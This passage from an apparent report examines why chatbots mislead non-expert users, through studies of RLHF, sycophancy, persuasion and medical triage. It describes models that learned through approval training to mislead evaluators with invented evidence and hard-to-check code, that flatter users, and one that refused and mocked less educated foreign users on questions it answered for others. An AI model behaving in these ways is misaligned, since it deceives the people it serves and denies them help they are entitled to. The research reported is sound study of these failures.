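Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 4 and of 8, and the opponent has revealed 8, 16 and 40. All three are still possible. A cautious algorithm that produces only multiples of 8 cannot be wrong, whichever candidate is correct. But if the opponent picked the multiples of 2, the algorithm leaves out three quarters of the valid numbers. Producing every even number would include them all, but most of the output would be wrong if the answer is the multiples of 8.

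Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas formalized this tension between validity and breadth in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They define an algorithm as generating with breadth if, given enough examples, it becomes able to produce every string in the language that it has not yet seen. They proved that, for many collections of languages, any algorithm that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or be unable to produce some valid ones. Researchers call the inability to produce some valid strings "mode collapse".

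Later work found that not all breadth has to be lost. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured breadth by density, roughly the share of the language that an algorithm's output covers in the long run. This share could be zero with existing algorithms, but Kleinberg and Wei built one that keeps it above zero and still eventually avoids errors. How broad such an algorithm can be for a given collection of languages was still an open question when *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) addressed it in November 2026.

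*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines the other side of the trade-off by letting an algorithm make mistakes indefinitely, as long as their rate stays below a set limit. Such algorithms can handle some collections of languages that no algorithm can handle without errors, and raising the limit makes more collections manageable.

None of these proofs gives a figure for a real chatbot. They concern abstract sets of strings and an opponent who may choose the worst case. Breadth, as defined there, also differs from the share of questions a chatbot answers. But the proofs make it unlikely that a developer could remove every false answer without also losing some valid ones. The first to go would probably be answers about rare conditions, small organisations and local rules, where a model has the least information and a user may have nobody else to ask.

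## How training on human approval favours agreeable and persuasive answers

Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a letter to a landlord or advice about a quarrel with a sister, can't be marked right or wrong against an answer key. For these requests, developers rely heavily on people's opinions of the answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People approve of some false answers, and RLHF rewards those too.

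### From ratings to a reward

In the usual version of RLHF, a model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

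Reward models commonly use a simple formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training sets the scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters choose one over the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' choices. If raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the wrong answer ends up a point ahead, and the assistant learns to write more answers like it.

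Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 50% plus 40% of the other 50%, or 70%. Training could raise this to 82.5% by making the model right about 71% of the time, or by keeping its accuracy at 50% and making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn.

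### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice by comparing the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read carefully in that time. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks were paid more for correct judgements.

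Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

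| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

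Carelessness does not explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

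The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In one case the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. On one programming task, the trained model's solution passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, yet it passed every test that its evaluator wrote. Its code was also more tangled, which made the mistake harder to find by reading.

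Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these models.

The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for the programming task only imitated human approval. The evaluators were competent but short of time, and Wen and colleagues did not compare them with less capable ones. Someone who asks about a tax rule without the law in front of them has less to check the answer against than these evaluators had, though perhaps more time.

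### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial product went wrong in a similar way the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

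*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's post-training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

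OpenAI's standard tests before the update's release looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial was a poor way to find a fault in the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

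OpenAI also acknowledged that it had mostly used its tests of hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block releases. It promised to treat both problems as possible reasons to stop a launch.

This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so we cannot tell from it how much of the change came from approval. The explanation is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer one in which it had not trusted its customers' ratings too much.

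### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March, measured how common social sycophancy was and how it affected people. Cheng and colleagues use the term for a model's tendency to affirm a user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user's words. For example, it might flatter someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" by replying that they did what was right for them.

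Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Some prompts were ordinary requests for advice. Others described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The remaining 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the forum had decided they were.

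On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the author in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. People endorsed 39% of actions in the ordinary advice questions, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%.

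Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
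|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering answers. They rated the quality of these answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that participants rated flattering and critical answers about equally objective. Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no obvious reason to doubt it, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more effect on participants who thought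 the adviser was objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

The study compared the flattering chatbot only with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but readers often took neutrality as approval. They measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the study does not show whether participants later apologised. Even so, if ordinary users rate flattery above criticism, a reward model that predicts their ratings accurately will do the same.

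### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that it is hard to make a chatbot friendly without also making it agreeable. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

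Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models the same questions before and after training, covering general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets, and their error rate on medical questions was 8.6 percentage points higher. They then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship with the model, the importance of the answer, or a mistaken belief.

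| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness and false beliefs each widened the gap in errors between the warm and original models by about the same amount, and the combination widened it only slightly more. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness had the largest effect of any feeling or circumstance tested, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. False beliefs also increased errors in the original models, so the danger existed before the models were made warmer. A distressed person who thinks they have found the cause of their symptoms may express both sadness and a false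 belief in one message.

The training process alone does not explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at those tests could easily miss the problem.

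These models learned from examples alone, without human ratings, so approval cannot be the only cause of agreeable errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's writing may link kindness with avoiding contradiction, and that a model learns the two together. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, which is relevant to small companies that build companion apps on someone else's model. Commercial developers may have better methods, such as training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, though it is unclear whether these would keep a model both kind and honest.

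### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An answer can win approval by agreeing with the user or by making a good case. The largest test of how persuasion relates to accuracy is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group. GPT-4o and human fact-checkers counted the factual claims in the conversations, and a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of them.

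Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or statements that looked like facts. A model told to focus on information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

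Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower. Both versions were probably the same size, so OpenAI's post-training seems to explain the difference. When the newer version was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

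Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The result supports Wen and colleagues' finding with far more people and some much larger models. However, the reward was a change of opinion rather than approval, and the loss of accuracy was small.

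False claims do not seem to make a language model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of trying to make many claims. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

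Using the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, a model made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. According to Scientific American, a related study found that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

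These chatbots had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. The participants were also paid, and people at home may not sit through a long political argument. But a request for help can produce similar answers, full of specific figures that a non-expert can't check.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters like agreement and the model learns to provide it. Research published in October 2026 suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

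Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the point in training at which models begin to give way when a user disagrees. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 openly available models, from early text training to release. They gave each version a short moral account, such as one by a person who deliberately put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, followed by a verdict they had written as the assistant's reply. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured yielding by how much more often the model changed the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

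Most of the models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added instruction-style data to the later part of text training. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded in the earliest version available, but Apertus 8B yielded little until post-training. Across 29 of the models, post-training raised the effect in some and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

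Post-training had more influence on which questions made a model give in to pressure. Huang and Cai used earlier versions of Tülu-3 8B to predict the questions on which the released model would give in. After they accounted for how the model behaved without pressure, using the version saved after training on people's preferences removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%. Two chatbots may therefore have the same average sycophancy score but mislead different people.

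These results weaken the claim that approval training creates sycophancy, but they do not rule out that it contributes. Even before post-training, a model can have been trained on text written in the style of a chatbot conversation, as OLMo-3 was. Some of that text may come from assistants already trained on human ratings. The main test also concerned moral verdicts, and changing a moral verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

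#### When it is reasonable to change an answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is a useful ability applied badly. A model should change its answer when a user supplies new evidence. A tenant who writes that the law changed last month may well be right. On this view, a model is sycophantic when it gives an unsupported opinion more weight than it deserves.

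Researchers tested four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a claim that a wrong answer was right and varied the source of the claim. The models followed the user's claim more often than one from an unspecified third party, but they followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool even more often. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

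If models agree in order to please, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would read the reply or that only an independent grader would, and this made little difference to how much they agreed. The result is good evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to whoever will read them. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a habit learned through approval could persist without it.

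Making a model less sycophantic can also make it less willing to accept answers from trustworthy sources. In a test that also included claims correcting a model's mistakes, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt either kind of answer. In openly available models, removing a tiny set of the internal weights that support sycophancy had the same effect and left most other abilities intact. A model that rarely changes its answer is less likely to agree with a user's mistaken hunch, but it may also disregard a hospital letter that the user pastes in.

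#### One score for several behaviours

How sycophantic a model appears can depend on how the user objects. Many researchers report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled conversations with 11 recent commercial models and found that the wording of the objection changed the models' ranking almost completely. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often when the user questioned its answer than when the user stated an opinion.

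Queen and Zou's conclusion that models no longer abandon correct answers when challenged may therefore be too reassuring when users have their own opinion. A model can keep its correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" but abandon it when the user says "I think it's the other one."

Huang and Zhang also found that the effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied between attempts. If this holds for facts as well as moral judgements, a naive user's wrong guess will do the most damage on obscure subjects, where the model is least certain.

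A flip rate, the share of answers a model changes under pressure, does not distinguish correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer. Researchers could tell the two apart in arithmetic, where one model reworked the problem and fixed its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without showing any working.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

Chatbots can also correct people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a language model lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is a serious objection to the claim that persuasive chatbots inevitably mislead. Believers in a conspiracy theory often know many details about it, and a model can keep answering those details one by one for longer than most friends or relatives would.

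The political experiments help to explain why this can work. If persuasion depends more on how many relevant facts a chatbot gives than on whether some are false, an accurate chatbot need not be less persuasive. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, training openly available models on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. The effects can last in politics too, as participants kept 36% to 42% of their original change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o.

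A chatbot meant to challenge a false belief has a different aim from one meant to earn a good rating from the person who holds it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the warm models were more likely than the original versions to endorse conspiracy theories, although both had the same facts available. To someone who cannot check the claims, a correction and a convincing error can look much the same, because both confidently list what appear to be specific facts.

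## How a non-expert's questions and circumstances lead to worse answers

A person asking a chatbot about a headache has to decide which facts to mention, and may not know that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly. Exam questions are written by someone who knows the answer and includes the facts needed to reach it, so a model can score well on tests and still mislead the people who use it.

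### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill. The scenarios ranged from a young man with a severe headache after a night out to a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

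Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for naming at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

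| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | Under about 48% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users named one less than 34.5% of the time, we can infer that the controls did so less than about 48% of the time.

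People with a chatbot were therefore worse at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding what to do about it. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models themselves named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases but recommended the right action in only 56%, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

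The trial compared chatbots with search engines and the NHS website, which are fairly good alternatives, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than having nothing to consult. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in an interview with Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the advice is much better than nothing when care is expensive or hard to get. The trial's participants were also healthy people paid £2.25. Someone in real pain might try harder to describe it, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

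#### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with participants. Conversations in which they never mentioned one therefore account for roughly 26 percentage points of the fall from about 95% to under 35%. Participants who saw a relevant condition but left it out of their final answer account for at least another 34 percentage points.

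To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards an answer about stress. Andrew Bean told Riddle that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient wouldn't think to mention.

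Answers also changed with small differences in wording. Two participants each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light to GPT-4o. These were symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One participant got advice to seek emergency care. The other got a reply, quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), that it might be a migraine or tension headache, with a suggestion to rest in a dark, quiet room.

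This has become the trial's best-known example of inconsistency, but of the two people, only the one sent to hospital had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed. The other person's worse answer was therefore partly due to missing information. A doctor who heard about the headache and stiff neck would have asked how the headache started, whereas GPT-4o offered a reassuring explanation. The error is convincing because resting in the dark is sensible advice for a migraine, and the patient has no reason to think that one unmentioned detail would change it.

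The third problem was that the models mixed correct and incorrect suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they did little better than someone choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, it recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed when a model was wrong. One guided Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

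#### Why tests without people missed the problem

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but these scores were a poor guide to how well people would do when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

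Simulated patients were not a good substitute either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices of action were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Scenarios where simulated patients struggled to choose the right action were only slightly more likely to be hard for real participants, and how well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real participants did.

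Much of the research on chatbots, including the multi-turn tests by Fan and colleagues, uses a language model as the user. These simulated users may be good enough for comparing models, but they probably describe their problems more completely than people do.

### Trials with newer models

The Oxford participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. OpenAI made the same objection to Riddle and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that people using them would necessarily do better.

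Progress on medical advice has been uneven even in tests that involve no users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 case descriptions, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although reasoning models had become better at recognising when a patient could stay at home.

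*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that more recent models did better on questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Acceptable advice on urgency | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

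All three models made this mistake more often when the patient was at high risk. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 50 high-risk responses per model. The questions were again sent directly to the models.

One of Google's newer chatbots took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation under the preset safety rules, although up to six conversations needed a correction or addition from them. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history. The result is encouraging for supervised use, but a patient using a chatbot at home has no physician watching to correct its errors.

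*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) went further by letting people in the United States use an AI agent before a medical appointment. It admitted only English-speaking adults who used the Google Health app on an Android phone, and excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders. The main analysis also left out anyone who never had a substantive conversation about their health with the agent. These restrictions are reasonable for an early trial, but they remove many of the people most likely to be harmed. Preparing for an appointment is also safer than deciding whether to make one, because a doctor will soon hear about the symptoms anyway.

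### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how they wrote 60 patient scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and had three physicians decide how urgent each one was. They then collected 960 responses by giving ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each scenario. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance.

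ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the emergencies in its test scenarios. It correctly handled textbook cases, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A reader without medical training would probably follow that advice, because the explanation suggests that the system has already taken the danger into account.

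It also directed users to a suicide crisis line inconsistently, doing so more reliably in some lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

#### How much the exam format explains

According to Riddle, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people really use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, made a similar criticism and tested it in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They point out that Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompts required the chatbot to choose from options A to D, rely only on the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

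They tried five other leading models on 17 scenarios, using both this format and messages written as a patient might write them. The natural messages raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. The effect of the lettered options was much larger on an asthma case that they studied in detail, running each model 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care, in its own words |
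|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Each of two Claude models | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is good evidence that the 52% figure depends heavily on the format and is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in ordinary use. It does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, and they used language models to write their scenarios and judge the free-text answers. The models they tested always recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in these scenarios. But with the original study's prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 9 of 16 versions of that case. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts improved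 some models' answers and made others' worse. Even with natural messages, about three in ten recommendations were wrong.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that models would do even better in a real conversation, because they could ask questions. In the Oxford trial, however, models that could ask questions did worse with people than they did alone. Current models may be better than GPT-4o at drawing out details, but single-message tests can't show whether they are.

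Ramaswamy and colleagues' result on played-down symptoms holds up better against the criticism than their other results. When someone in the scenario played down the symptoms, recommendations shifted markedly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. If 10% of recommendations would otherwise have been not urgent enough, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 57%. The exam format was the same with and without the remark, so the format alone cannot explain the shift, though it may have affected the shift's size. In the Macquarie tests, Claude Opus 4.6's answers also varied most in the versions that included such a remark.

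A patient who says they are embarrassed to make a fuss, or that their husband thinks it is only indigestion, may get worse advice for the same symptoms. It is hard for a developer to train a model to ignore such remarks because they are useful in many other conversations.

### When the model is told who is asking

A model can also give worse answers because of what it infers about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those given without one. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions) and SciQ (1,000 school-level science questions).

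On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The effect was weaker on SciQ, where GPT-4's slight decline for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made little difference, except that Claude Opus did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions.

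Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users much more often:

| Model | Refusals, no biography | Refusals, less educated non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of Claude Opus's refusals to less educated users. The rate was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. In some refusals, Claude Opus wrote that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village and that it did not want to mislead them by guessing, yet it answered the same question correctly for other users. Such refusals depend on the user's background rather than on whether the model can answer correctly, even though they look like caution.

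Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains prejudices against non-native speakers. They also suggest that raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Their experiment tested neither explanation.

#### What the biographies can show

The experiment changes only the biography, so it shows that information about a user can make a model's answers less accurate, but not how often this happens. Few people begin a science question by describing their village and schooling, and the researchers acknowledge that most of their biographies came from language models, which tend to exaggerate stereotypes. Non-native speakers might instead reveal their background through grammar and word choice, which could have a smaller effect or cause a different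 problem, such as the model misunderstanding the question. The test also used multiple-choice questions in English and did not involve anyone from the groups described.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The closest recent evidence is the ChatGPT Health test, which found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, as Epocrates notes. But the test did not vary education or English proficiency, the characteristics that mattered most in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. It therefore doesn't show whether the gap they found for users with limited English has closed.

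### How errors build up over a conversation

A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including the user's mistakes and its own. Fan and colleagues found that some incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. A user's false belief can persist in the same way, even after the user retracts it.

#### False claims that persist

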